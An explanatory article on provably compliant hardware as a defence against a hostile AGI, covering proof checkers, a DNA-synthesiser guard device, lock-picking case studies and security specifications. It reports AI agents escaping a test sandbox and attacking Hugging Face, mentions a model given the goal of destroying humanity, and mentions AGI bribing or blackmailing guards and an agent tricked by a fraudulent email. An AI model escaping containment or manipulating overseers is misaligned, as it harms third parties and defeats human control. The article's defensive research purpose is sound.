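# Provably Compliant Hardware: Formal Models of Devices, Adversaries and Outcomes for Security against Adversarial AGI

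## What provably compliant hardware is

Provably compliant hardware (PCH) is physical hardware whose makers have mathematically proved that it meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what the device must do and must never do. The idea comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed guarding dangerous machines, such as DNA synthesisers, military drones and the processors that run AI, with secure devices that permit an action only when it satisfies a fixed rule. The proofs would follow the style of theoretical cryptography, where a security claim covers every strategy open to a given kind of attacker, including strategies nobody has thought of yet.

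### Why the proposal assumes a hostile AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. Much AGI safety research tries to align an AI's behaviour with human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro considered that work valuable but insufficient, because careful laboratories do not control what everyone else does. When Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, someone leaked it within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another, openly available model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore assumed the worst case, in which a malicious AGI exists, or an obedient one is in malicious hands, and it can break into computers at least as well as the best human hackers.

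The premise has since become less hypothetical. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, recount how AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

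Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful acts, and that those acts need equipment. Defenders can guard that equipment even if they can't count on the AGI being benevolent or on there being no AGI. In a scenario they take from the Center for AI Safety, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and spread it with drones. Checks could be built into the design software, the processors it runs on, the factories that make those processors, the synthesiser and the drones. Tegmark and Omohundro reject human guards because an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs). Their subtitle presents proof as the only adequate protection, which is a separate claim from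 its being a good one.

### Contracts, hardware and code

The scheme's central component is the provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it permits a physical action. The name alludes to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. A provable contract might check a digital signature, a zero-knowledge proof (which establishes a fact without revealing anything else), or a full proof about a piece of software.

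Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware (PCH) twice, once as hardware governed by a provable contract and once, more broadly, as any hardware that provably meets a formal specification. The broader definition is more useful because it also covers their simplest example, a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. Their other examples include a plane that will not fly into buildings, a GPU that runs software only with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser that operates only with a proof of safety.

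Rules need revision, and whoever can revise a machine's rules controls the machine. This is the reason for the provable meta-contract, which is secure hardware that controls how people create and update other provable contracts. It might contain a voting procedure or require every contract to respect local law.

The GPU example depends on an older invention. Proof-carrying code (PCC) is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Tegmark and Omohundro credit George Necula's 1998 thesis, though Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already described it as a way for an operating system to accept programs from untrusted sources. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the procedure in detail:

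1. The party that will run the code, the consumer, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer compiles a program and proves that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer computes from the program a logical formula, the verification condition, whose provability guarantees safe execution. For an instruction that reads memory, the formula requires that the address be one the program may read.
4. A simple checker confirms that the supplied proof establishes exactly that formula. The program can then run any number of times without further checks.

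The consumer derives the formula to be proved and the producer supplies only the proof, so the producer cannot substitute an easier theorem. If an attacker tampers with the package in transit, the check usually fails. In the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

### Why a short program can check a long proof

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a design meets its specification, with both written in a formal language and a computer checking every step. Engineers more often rely on tests, but Kang and Kim explain why tests fall short for security. One working exploit is enough to prove the claim that a program has an exploit, but the claim that it has none covers every possible input. No finite list of passed tests can establish that second claim, though a finite proof can. (Logicians write $\Sigma_1$ for the first form of claim and $\Pi_1$ for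 the second, hence the title of Kang and Kim's paper.) Strictly, the theorem of Turing's that they build on concerns arbitrary programs, and one could in principle exhaustively test a small device with finitely many states. In practice, even an order for 300 letters of DNA allows more than $10^{180}$ sequences, far too many to test.

Finding a proof can be very hard because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. A checker only has to go through the proof line by line and test whether each line follows from earlier ones by a listed rule. If two earlier lines read "A" and "A implies B", the next may read "B", and confirming this only requires comparing symbols, regardless of what A and B mean. In Metamath, a language for formal proofs, the basic operation is substitution, and Raph Levien wrote a complete checker for it in about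 300 lines of Python. The main Metamath library holds over 40,000 proofs.

Writing a proof can take far more work than checking it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents took just under two weeks and about six billion tokens of output to write a proof of that theorem for the proof assistant Lean. Anthropic counted 29,511 intermediate theorems in about 13 million lines of code. Nobody has to read them, because Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, checks them mechanically from three axioms. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro would let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker.

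Even a sound checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem if any definition in the specification is mistaken. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes an effort to minimise the text that a user of proof-carrying code must trust, which brought it below 2,700 lines. The specification took up 1,865 of these lines, of which 1,465 described the encoding and effect of the Sparc processor's instructions and 105 stated the safety rule. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives a simple example of a mistaken definition: if the formal definition of integer multiplication does not describe integer multiplication, a theorem that uses it does not mean what it appears to mean.

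Proofs about software rely on those Sparc definitions of how the processor should behave, but they don't show that the physical chip behaves that way. Appel and colleagues assumed it does, whereas PCH has to prove it.

Even small proof checkers can have bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" past the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of an OpenAI model. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that one such proof is enough to ruin the system, because every other statement follows from it. Six days later, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which could be exploited even under the procedure they recommend for checking proofs from dishonest sources.

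The usual remedy is to run several checkers written by different people. The main Metamath library is checked by five, in five programming languages, which is meant to make a shared bug unlikely. This works better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in an independent checker. A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker itself. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for extensions to the Linux operating system, with machine-checked proofs that its logic is sound and that its running time and memory use grow only linearly. Lean checked those proofs, so trusting this checker still requires trusting Lean, though many people examine Lean.

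### The guard device

Suppose a small sealed box, called the guard device, sits between a DNA synthesiser and the computer that sends it orders. This is about the simplest useful kind of provable contract. The guard device holds a secret key and the public key of an authority that vets orders. Each order must carry an authorisation, which is a digital signature that only this authority can produce for that particular DNA sequence. The guard device checks the signature with the public key and, if it is valid, uses the secret key to seal a start command. The synthesiser ignores any command without this seal, so it does not run an order whose signature is missing or invalid.

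The guard device cannot tell a vaccine component from a pathogen, so the authority has to decide which sequences to sign. This keeps the formal rule short, but the rule has to apply to the sequence that the synthesiser will build. If the guard device and the synthesiser interpreted the same file differently, the authority could sign one sequence and the synthesiser could make another. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a solver misread its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem.

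*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops a closely related approach in software. An AI agent can use its tools only through a program called the Airlock, and every request must come with a proof that it respects an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money and may send a passport only to a designated consulate. Like Necula's consumer, the Airlock itself forms the statement that the proof must establish. If a fraudulent email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport elsewhere, that statement is false, so no proof of it can pass the check and the request fails even if no one has detected the fraud.

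Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds for every agent, including malicious ones, under assumptions that do not concern the agent. One assumption is that the Airlock runs as written on its host computer. The parties confirm this by remote attestation, in which the host's hardware provides cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. Attestation therefore requires a guarantee about the hardware itself, which PCH would provide.

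### The form of the theorem

A security theorem about the guard device, or about any other PCH, takes this form:

$$\text{Given } P:\quad \text{for every attacker } a \in A,\quad \Pr[\,a \text{ interacting with } D \text{ causes an outcome in } F\,] \le \varepsilon$$

- $D$ is the formal model of the device's design.
- $A$ is the adversary class, the set of all attackers with a stated kind of access and stated resources, whatever their strategy.
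- $F$ is the set of forbidden outcomes, such as the synthesiser running an order that the authority never signed.
- $P$ is the list of physical assumptions, the claims about the material world that the proof takes as given.
- $\varepsilon$ is the security bound, the largest probability with which any attacker in the class can cause a forbidden outcome.

A complete specification also lists required outcomes, since a box that never lets the synthesiser start would satisfy the inequality with $\varepsilon = 0$.

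The theorem is interesting against an AGI because it holds for every attacker in the class. The proof assumes nothing about what the attacker will try, so greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker who stays within the class. A lucky guess can still succeed, which is why $\varepsilon$ is seldom zero. Suppose the seal on the start command is a string of 128 bits that looks random to anyone without the secret key. An attacker who wires a computer straight to the synthesiser and submits $q$ guesses succeeds with probability at most about $q/2^{128}$, which is roughly $3 \times 10^{-27}$ for $q = 10^{12}$. The definition of $A$ has to specify the attacker's resources because the bound rises to 1 with enough guesses, unless the design itself stops the guessing.

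*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) came close to this form by proposing a project to show that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a designed system into a specified unsafe state. Omohundro added most of what was missing in the discussion below the post. He wrote that any formal security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that for the most critical infrastructure this class should include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. Where chance is involved, he expected a provable bound on the probability of failure, often without the possibility of certainty. He also warned that an adversary may attack the assumptions. For example, an engineer's calculation for a steel beam assumes ordinary steel, so someone who tampers with the beam's manufacture can make the calculation useless even if it contains no errors.

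That warning is about $P$, and it qualifies some of what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023. They said that a system under a provable contract complies because violation is "provably physically impossible". A proof can establish impossibility, or near-impossibility, in the model, but this holds for the built object only as far as $P$ is true. A good example is their report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof about those launch controls could have been valid but useless if it assumed that the code was chosen at random.

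### The missing models

Tegmark and Omohundro called for formal models of hardware designs, an adversary's capabilities, and acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, but did not supply these models. Their paper contains no theorem of the form above for any device. Its closing list of challenge problems includes much of the missing work.

Problem 9.7 asks for a general framework for provably compliant hardware (PCH). Tegmark and Omohundro observe that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, so the task is to bound the error of the approximation and use that to bound the behaviour of a device such as a lock, motor or synthesiser. Problem 9.9 asks for formal models of tamper detection, ideally with a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. Problem 9.10 covers sensors, because an attacker may feed a camera a false picture. Problem 9.11 concerns hardware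 that inspectors can examine for planted flaws. The motivating example is a published attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip slowly charges each time a rare instruction runs, until it opens a back door. Problem 9.12 asks for a version of John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts that applies to networks of provable contracts. Von Neumann assumed that parts fail at random, but in this problem an enemy chooses the failures.

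These five problems concern $D$, $A$ and $P$, and none covers how to write down $F$. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted that task to stay with humans, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is left out.

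## A mechanical lock as a first example of the three models

A door lock needs the same three models as a chip, but its workings are much easier to picture. *Provably Safe AI* proposes a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" as one of its projects. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest simulating lock designs and the ways people pick them, verifying existing designs, and having AI generate new ones that provably resist all mechanical picking. Another of the projects is a formal model of mechanical engineering, which such a proof would need.

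### How the lock works

Most keyed door locks are pin tumbler locks. Blaze (2002), in *Cryptology and Physical Security*, analysed them with the methods of computer science. A cylinder called the plug sits inside a fixed shell, and turning the plug works the bolt. Springs push stacks of pins from the shell into the plug, which stops it from turning. Each stack has a cut across it at some height. The right key lifts every stack until its cut lies at the border between plug and shell, so the plug can turn. If one stack is too high or too low, the plug can't turn.

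The secret is the key's bitting, the list of depths to which the key is cut. According to Blaze, locks usually have four to seven pin stacks and four to ten possible depths for each. A lock with six pin stacks and ten depths has $10^6$, or one million, possible bittings.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers often define security through a game between a challenger, who sets up the system, and an attacker. For the lock, the game could go like this:

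1. The challenger chooses one of the million bittings at random and builds a lock for it.
2. The attacker receives the lock, shut, and complete drawings that show everything except the chosen bitting. The attacker does not receive the key.
3. The attacker does anything that the rules permit, for as long as they permit.
4. The attacker wins if the lock opens.

The drawings are the device model $D$. The rules in step 3 define the adversary class $A$, and the opening in step 4 is the forbidden outcome $F$. The required outcome is that the right key opens the lock.

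Giving the attacker the drawings follows the principle that security should depend only on the secrecy of keys, which Blaze traces back to locks. The lock trade has not always followed this principle. Blaze was told that the industry had known of one serious weakness for over half a century and had passed it along as folklore without warning customers.

Drawings can save an attacker a lot of time. Freezenet's *Works By Design ‘Unpickable’ Lock Picked By Georgia Jim* reports that Georgia Jim, a hobbyist, picked a lock made by Works By Design, an engineering channel on YouTube. He studied the schematics for about five hours and then picked the lock in 13 minutes. He estimated that without them he would have needed a month just to understand the mechanism. By that estimate, keeping the schematics secret would have protected the lock for a month, but a single leaked drawing would have removed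 that protection from every copy.

### A million trials or sixty

Suppose that each trial of a key tells the attacker only whether the lock is open or shut. The attacker may then have to try all 1,000,000 keys, and it is easy to prove that no strategy does better. Until the lock opens, every answer is "shut", so the attacker never learns anything that could guide the next choice beyond which keys have failed. Any strategy therefore amounts to a list of keys that the attacker could have written before starting. The challenger chose the bitting at random, so the chance that it is among the first $q$ keys on the list is at most

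$$\varepsilon = \frac{q}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

This is a small theorem of the kind that PCH requires. It applies to an AGI as well as a burglar, and neither can do better than trying the keys in numerical order. The bound depends on time because each trial takes seconds. At five seconds per key, an attacker can try 720 keys in an hour, which gives a 0.072% chance of success. Trying all million keys would take 58 days without a break.

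Now suppose that a trial also reveals whether one chosen position is right. The attacker can try the ten depths at the first position, keep the right one and move on to the second. Six positions with ten depths each take at most 60 trials. A lock with $P$ positions and $H$ depths requires up to $H^P$ trials without this information and at most $H \times P$ with it. Doubling the positions to twelve raises the first number to a trillion but the second only to 120, so adding pins does little to protect a lock that reveals this information.

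Ordinary locks leak in this way because manufacturers cannot make the parts perfectly. When a picker twists the plug lightly, small misalignments cause one pin stack to jam before the others. The picker lifts that stack until the plug gives slightly, which means the stack's cut has reached the border, and then looks for the next stack that jams.

The guard device could have the same weakness. Its 128-bit seal is 16 bytes long. If the synthesiser compared the bytes in order and stopped at the first wrong one, it would take slightly longer to reject a seal whose first byte was right. An attacker who could measure the delay would need at most $256 \times 16 = 4{,}096$ guesses instead of up to $2^{128}$. Information that a device unintentionally leaks, whether through timing, power use or the feel of a pin, is called a side channel.

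An attacker can learn too much from some locks even when each try reveals only "open" or "shut". In many buildings, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. Locksmiths usually do this by cutting each pin stack at two heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. The stacks work independently, so a lock with six of them opens with $2^6 = 64$ different keys, including every mixture of the tenant's and master's heights.

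Blaze showed how a tenant can exploit this. The tenant copies their own key but changes the depth at one position. If the copy still opens the door, the new depth is the master key's depth at that position. With ten depths, there are nine alternatives for each of the six positions, so at most 54 tests reveal the whole master key. The attack requires only a file, some blank keys and one door that the tenant is allowed to open.

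The theorem above doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that the attacker starts without a key and that the lock has only one bitting. A landlord needs a different adversary class, in which the attacker holds a valid key, and a different forbidden outcome, in which that attacker opens somebody else's door.

### Separating the reader from the checker

A reader of *Provably Safe AI* asked whether a key with electronically adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that he would like locks to resist that too. In today's locks, the same pins sense the pattern on the key and check whether it is correct, and pickers exploit this. As a general remedy, he proposed that one part of the lock sense the pattern and a physically isolated part check it. The part that an attacker can touch would then contain no information about the correct key.

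In terms of the game, a designer would have to prove two things about the hardware. One is that a failed attempt looks and feels the same whatever the secret is. If $D_k$ is the lock built for bitting $k$, and $\text{Obs}$ is everything the attacker can observe, then for any two bittings $k$ and $k'$

$$\text{Obs}(D_k, x) = \text{Obs}(D_{k'}, x)$$

for every series of attempts $x$ that opens neither lock. The designer also has to show that a single attempt can match only one bitting, which is false for the master-keyed lock. With both facts, the bound of $q/1{,}000{,}000$ follows from the argument about lists.

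Andrew Magill designed a lock on a similar principle. On his page about it, *Enclave*, he argues that tighter tolerances and odd-shaped keyways are only incremental improvements, because almost every lock still takes in a key and tests it at the same time. His design prevents the two steps from ever happening together.

The principle is not enough if the rest of the lock has weaknesses. In 2020 Shane Wighton, of the YouTube channel Stuff Made Here, built a lock that, as one Hackaday reader describes it, copied the key's measurements to intermediate pins and tested those instead. A local locksmith failed to pick it with standard techniques, according to Hackaday's *making a unpickable lock* (2020), but this ruled out only the techniques he tried. A well-known picker called the LockPickingLawyer then found several easy ways to open it.

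A proof would also have to allow for imprecise parts. Omohundro points out that it only needs to put bounds on a system's behaviour, not predict it exactly. If every pin's length lies within a known interval, a computer can work out an interval for each clearance in the lock and show that none reaches a dangerous value. The simplest version of this method, plain interval arithmetic, can give bounds that are far too wide. Omohundro's example is $x - x$, which is always 0. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. A prover has to keep track of such connections, or it may fail to verify a good lock.

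Even then, two real locks with different bittings would be unlikely to feel exactly the same. The equation could hold only approximately, so the designer would need a bound on how much information the difference reveals. Cryptographers have proved theorems about electronic devices that leak a limited amount of information.

### The Works By Design lock

In April 2026, Works By Design presented a lock with a hidden keyway, which Hackaday described in *Making The Most Pick-Proof Lock Yet* (2026). The keyhole of an ordinary lock leads straight to the pins. To open this lock, the user inserts the key and turns a handle, which carries the blade away from the keyhole and presses it against pins deeper inside. By then there is no longer a clear path from the keyhole to the pins. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes the mechanism as moving behind a solid barrier.

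The designer also guarded against bumping, in which a burglar inserts a key filed down at every position and taps it with a mallet to make the pins jump. A special pin freezes the mechanism in response to a knock. A locksmith who had seen the computer model of the lock could not open it.

A picker known as Lock Noob then defeated it by impressioning, which means making a working key from the marks that a lock leaves on a blank one. He put a brass blank into the lock and gently forced the mechanism to turn, so that the pins marked the soft metal wherever the blank was still too high. He then took the blank out, filed the marked places a little and repeated the process until the lock opened. This took more than an hour according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock*, and two hours according to TechEBlog's *Picking Works by Design Unpickable NPX Lock*.

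The design did not account for how much information the key blank could carry back out. The barrier was meant to keep picks away from the pins, but the blank went behind it, touched the pins and came back out with marks where they had pressed. These marks can reveal more than the one-position test above because they cover several positions at once. If every mark were perfectly clear, an attacker could start with an uncut blank and lower each marked position by one depth after each trial. A lock with ten depths would then open by the tenth trial, however many positions it had.

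A member of the group Lock Pickers United had raised the possibility of impressioning before the test, and the designer had fitted one plastic pin to make it harder. TechEBlog reports that this pin left no mark, but the brass pins did. If each pin has ten possible depths, an attacker who knows all the others has at most ten keys to try.

Lock Noob had more information than the game above allows. He had already opened the lock with its own key and taken it apart, and Hackaday notes that he knew the bitting depths. An attacker in the game could learn from the drawings which depths the lock can use, but is not allowed to see the cuts on the actual key. His test is therefore weak evidence of how long a stranger would need. It is much better evidence of the leak, because the pins would mark a blank key whoever used it.

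Omohundro's separation would have removed this leak. The Works By Design lock is meant to hide the pins from tools, but it still tests the key by touching it with the pins that hold the secret. If the blank touched only a reader that was identical in every lock, an attacker could not learn the bitting from the marks on the blank.

### What counts as picking

In Blaze's terms, Lock Noob did not pick the lock. Blaze uses "picking" for setting the pins without a key and "impressioning" for fabricating a key that works. Even if someone proved that no tool can pick a certain lock, a burglar with a blank key and a file might still get in. The value of a proof depends on which openings its definition forbids:

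| Forbidden outcome | Result of Lock Noob's test | What a proof would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the pins with a tool instead of a key | Did not happen | Impressioning |
| Someone picks or impressions the lock within ten minutes | Did not happen | The same attack over an hour |
| Someone opens the lock without its key and without drilling or cutting into it | Happened | Drilling and cutting |
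| Someone opens the lock in any way without its key | Happened | Theft of the key |

The ten-minute limit comes from commercial practice. According to a commenter on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, respectable makers rate a lock instead of calling it unpickable. The rating is usually the minimum time that someone with stated tools would need to open it, and the UL 437 standard requires ten minutes of resistance to picking and impressioning. Another American standard, for high-security cylinders, covers key control, forced entry and covert entry. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that that standard's tests often miss ways of bypassing the lock and attacks that combine several methods.

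The claim in the last row of the table would be the most valuable to prove, but it is false for ordinary locks because an angle grinder opens them. A mechanical lock can't destroy its secret when attacked, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want provable contracts to erase their keys upon sensing tampering.

A useful specification for a lock would limit the attacker's means instead of using the word "picking". It might allow any object that fits through the keyhole, any force up to a stated number of newtons and any strategy for 24 hours. This would cover impressioning and the electronic key even if nobody had thought of them. The designer's physical model would still have to include the fact that brass takes marks. If the model treated every key as perfectly rigid, the designer could prove the lock secure and Lock Noob's method would still open it.

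The specification must also cover what the attacker can do away from the lock. Schneier on Security's *Copying a Key by Listening to It in Action* discusses how the sound of a key entering a lock can reveal the key's shape. One commenter estimates that, for a six-pin lock, this replaces a search through a million possible keys with six measurements. Omohundro's separation would not necessarily help, since the sound comes from the genuine key as the lock reads it. The game excludes this attack only because its attacker is never present when the owner comes home.

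A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* who had worked on provable security in cryptography feared this kind of gap. The commenter wrote that researchers in that field often prove a design secure and later find that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong, even after decades of work on the definitions. Far less work has gone into defining security for mechanical locks, although lock designers can learn from centuries of burglary.

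### The bet

Zac Hatfield-Dodds supported research on guaranteed-safe AI but had declined to co-author a paper on it because he found the paper too enthusiastic about formal verification. He called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the design or manufacture would fail, or that someone would pick the lock. He offered to bet on this, but Omohundro declined, saying that he didn't bet and had claimed only that such projects should happen, though he saw no huge barriers to them. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

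They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified that a lock design cannot be mechanically picked and has built at least three consistent copies.
- If such a lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced the lock, each gives half his stake to charity.
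- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that are secure against picking, and pickers must be able to study it in advance.

Hatfield-Dodds wanted three copies partly because a picker might bend a part during a contest. The requirement of 1,000 keys is modest, because someone with a quickly adjustable key could try them all in under an hour and a half at five seconds each. The parties would have to decide whether that counts as picking, a word they did not define. One commenter urged them to define it, but another replied that finding a sound definition was a large part of the problem and that a trusted arbiter should judge afterwards. The parties chose Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, who expected to defer to a majority vote of that team.

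At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9%, ignoring the charity outcome. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start in the preceding six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI assistance alone might advance the work. The Works By Design lock does not affect the bet, since its designer relied on prototypes and human testers and offered no formal proof.

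Neither man had declared a result in the discussion by July 2026, and the first deadline is 31 December 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins on that date because nobody has built a verified lock, he will have been right about the lack of effort, but the bet will not have tested whether such a lock can resist expert pickers.

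## Specifying what must never happen and what must still happen

The lock bet left the meaning of "mechanically picked" to an arbiter. A guard device has no arbiter, so its designers must specify in advance exactly what it must and must not do. They need at least three requirements: unauthorised orders never run, authorised orders still run, and the keys stay hidden. These requirements differ in logical form, which affects how anyone could prove that a device meets them or detect a violation.

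### Safety, liveness and secrecy

Computer scientists model a device's behaviour as a set of runs. A run is one possible history of everything that happens at the device's inputs and outputs, including the timing.

A safety requirement states that something bad never happens. The guard device's main safety requirement is that the synthesiser never runs an order that the authority has not signed. For every run, every DNA sequence $s$ and every time $t$:

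$$\text{the synthesiser starts } s \text{ at time } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the authority signed } s \text{ before } t$$

If a device violates this rule, a finite record can prove it. The record can stop when the unsigned order starts, because nothing that happens later could undo the violation.

The rule has a loophole, however. An attacker could record the sealed start command for a genuine order and play it back a hundred times. Each of those runs would follow a signature, so the rule would hold. If the authority meant to allow a single batch, the specification has to count:

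$$\text{number of starts of } s \text{ up to } t \;\le\; \text{number of authorisations of } s \text{ up to } t$$

To meet the stricter rule, each authorisation and each start command needs a serial number, and the equipment must store used numbers in memory that survives a power cut.

A liveness requirement states that something good eventually happens. For the guard device, the requirement is that every authorised order eventually runs. No finite record can prove a violation, because an order that is still waiting today might run tomorrow. Engineers therefore often add a deadline, such as ten minutes, so that a record of an order waiting eleven minutes proves a violation. With a deadline, the requirement is technically a safety requirement, although it serves the same purpose.

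Liveness also calls for a weaker adversary class than safety does, because anyone who can reach the guard device can stop authorised orders by smashing it, and no design can prevent that. The designers might promise that authorised orders run as long as the power is on and nobody has attacked the case, while promising safety even against attackers who open it.

Secrecy is harder to define because a single run cannot show whether a device keeps its key secret. Suppose the guard device rejects a forged order after three milliseconds. If it would have taken three milliseconds with any key, the attacker has learned nothing from the timing. If it would have taken four milliseconds with half of the possible keys, the attacker has ruled out that half. The attacker sees the same run in both cases, so a definition of secrecy has to compare runs with different keys. Computer scientists call a requirement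 on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. The equation for the lock was a hyperproperty because it required a failed attempt to look and feel the same for any two bittings.

As a result, designers can't establish secrecy by checking each run separately against a list of permitted behaviour. If the specification allows any delay between one and five milliseconds, a device could leak its key by encoding it in successive delays, and every run would still meet the specification.

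The lock's equation is too strict for the guard device, because the seal on a start command depends on the secret key. Two guard devices with different keys therefore produce visibly different seals for the same order. This does no harm as long as the seals don't help an attacker forge another seal or do anything else the designers want to prevent. Cryptographers make this condition precise by comparing the real device with an imaginary one.

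### The ideal device

The ideal device is imaginary and secure by definition. For the DNA synthesiser, it could be a box that nobody can open, with one private line to the authority and another to the synthesiser. The box stores each order the authority approves. When someone submits an order, the box looks for it in the store. If the order is there, the box starts the synthesiser once and deletes the entry. It reports only "started" or "refused", and it has no keys for an attacker to steal.

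The real device is secure if whatever an attacker achieves against it, some attacker could also achieve against the ideal device. To prove this, a cryptographer takes an arbitrary attacker $a$ on the real device and constructs a second attacker, the simulator $a'$, for the ideal one. The simulator runs a copy of $a$ and feeds it imitations of everything that the real device would have sent, including seals made with an invented key. If $a$ cannot detect the imitation, it acts as it would in a real attack. The proof has to show that no observer $Z$ within the permitted resources can tell the two situations apart, except with a small advantage:

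$$\big|\Pr[Z \text{ answers "real"} \mid \text{real device}, a] - \Pr[Z \text{ answers "real"} \mid \text{ideal device}, a']\big| \le \varepsilon$$

This definition implies the safety requirement. An unauthorised order never runs on the ideal device, so if one ran on the real device with probability above $\varepsilon$, an observer could tell the devices apart by watching for it. The definition also implies secrecy, because the simulator imitates everything the attacker sees without knowing the real key. The same argument covers harms nobody thought to list, which is the definition's main advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes.

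The ideal device is still a specification, and its designers can get it wrong. If the ideal device published every sequence it received, a real device that published customers' orders would count as secure. Many definitions of this kind also let the attacker delay messages indefinitely, since real attackers can cut cables. A proof based on such a definition does not guarantee liveness.

### Refusing wrongly and permitting wrongly

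Nuclear weapons engineers call their version of this problem "always/never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an unauthorised order. The two demands conflict because each added lock or code is one more thing that can fail during legitimate use. The launch code of eight zeros that Tegmark and Omohundro reported was easy to remember, which helped meet the "always" demand but weakened protection for "never".

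Some simple arithmetic shows the same conflict in the guard device. Suppose that one guard device wrongly permits 1 in 1,000 invalid orders and wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 valid ones, and that an engineer can combine several devices whose errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Invalid orders that run | Valid orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two devices, both must approve | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
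| Two devices, either may approve | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three devices, at least two must approve | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two devices, the engineer can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Adding a third device and taking a majority vote reduces both, provided the devices fail independently. That is a reasonable assumption for worn contacts but a poor one for attacks, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one device can use it on every identical copy. Voting is therefore more dependable for ensuring what must still happen than for preventing what must never happen.

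For a DNA synthesiser, a wrong refusal usually delays a laboratory's work, while a wrong permission could contribute to a pandemic. This is a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to erase the keys when the device senses tampering goes further, since a false alarm would then destroy a working device. But refusals can also weaken security, because if a guard device holds up too much legitimate work, laboratories will buy synthesisers without one wherever the law allows it.

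### Outcomes at the boundary and outcomes in the world

"No unsigned order runs" describes events at the guard device's boundary, and its designers can define every term in it. "Nobody makes harmful DNA" describes the world. To get from the first statement to the second, one needs at least three more premises:

- The authority signs only harmless sequences.
- The synthesiser builds exactly the sequence that the authority signed.
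- Every synthesiser within an attacker's reach has a guard device.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that formal proof cannot establish anything like the first premise in the near term. He objects to Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that AI design software would refuse to produce any biochemical design that was not provably safe for humans. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

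Dickson next objects that even a perfect simulation needs accurate data about its starting point. In 2024 scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. It took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The map also contained errors that people had to correct by hand, and they had corrected only hundreds of its roughly 57,000 cells. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees will be unavailable for most of the AI threats that matter most.

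Some proofs about physical systems don't require simulation. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on an ideal spring. A physicist can prove that the total energy never changes, and use that to bound how far the weight can move, without simulating its motion. But nobody has found a comparable law that limits what an unfamiliar virus can do in a human body. Dickson may overstate what a proof would require, but he is right that nobody can currently prove a new virus harmless.

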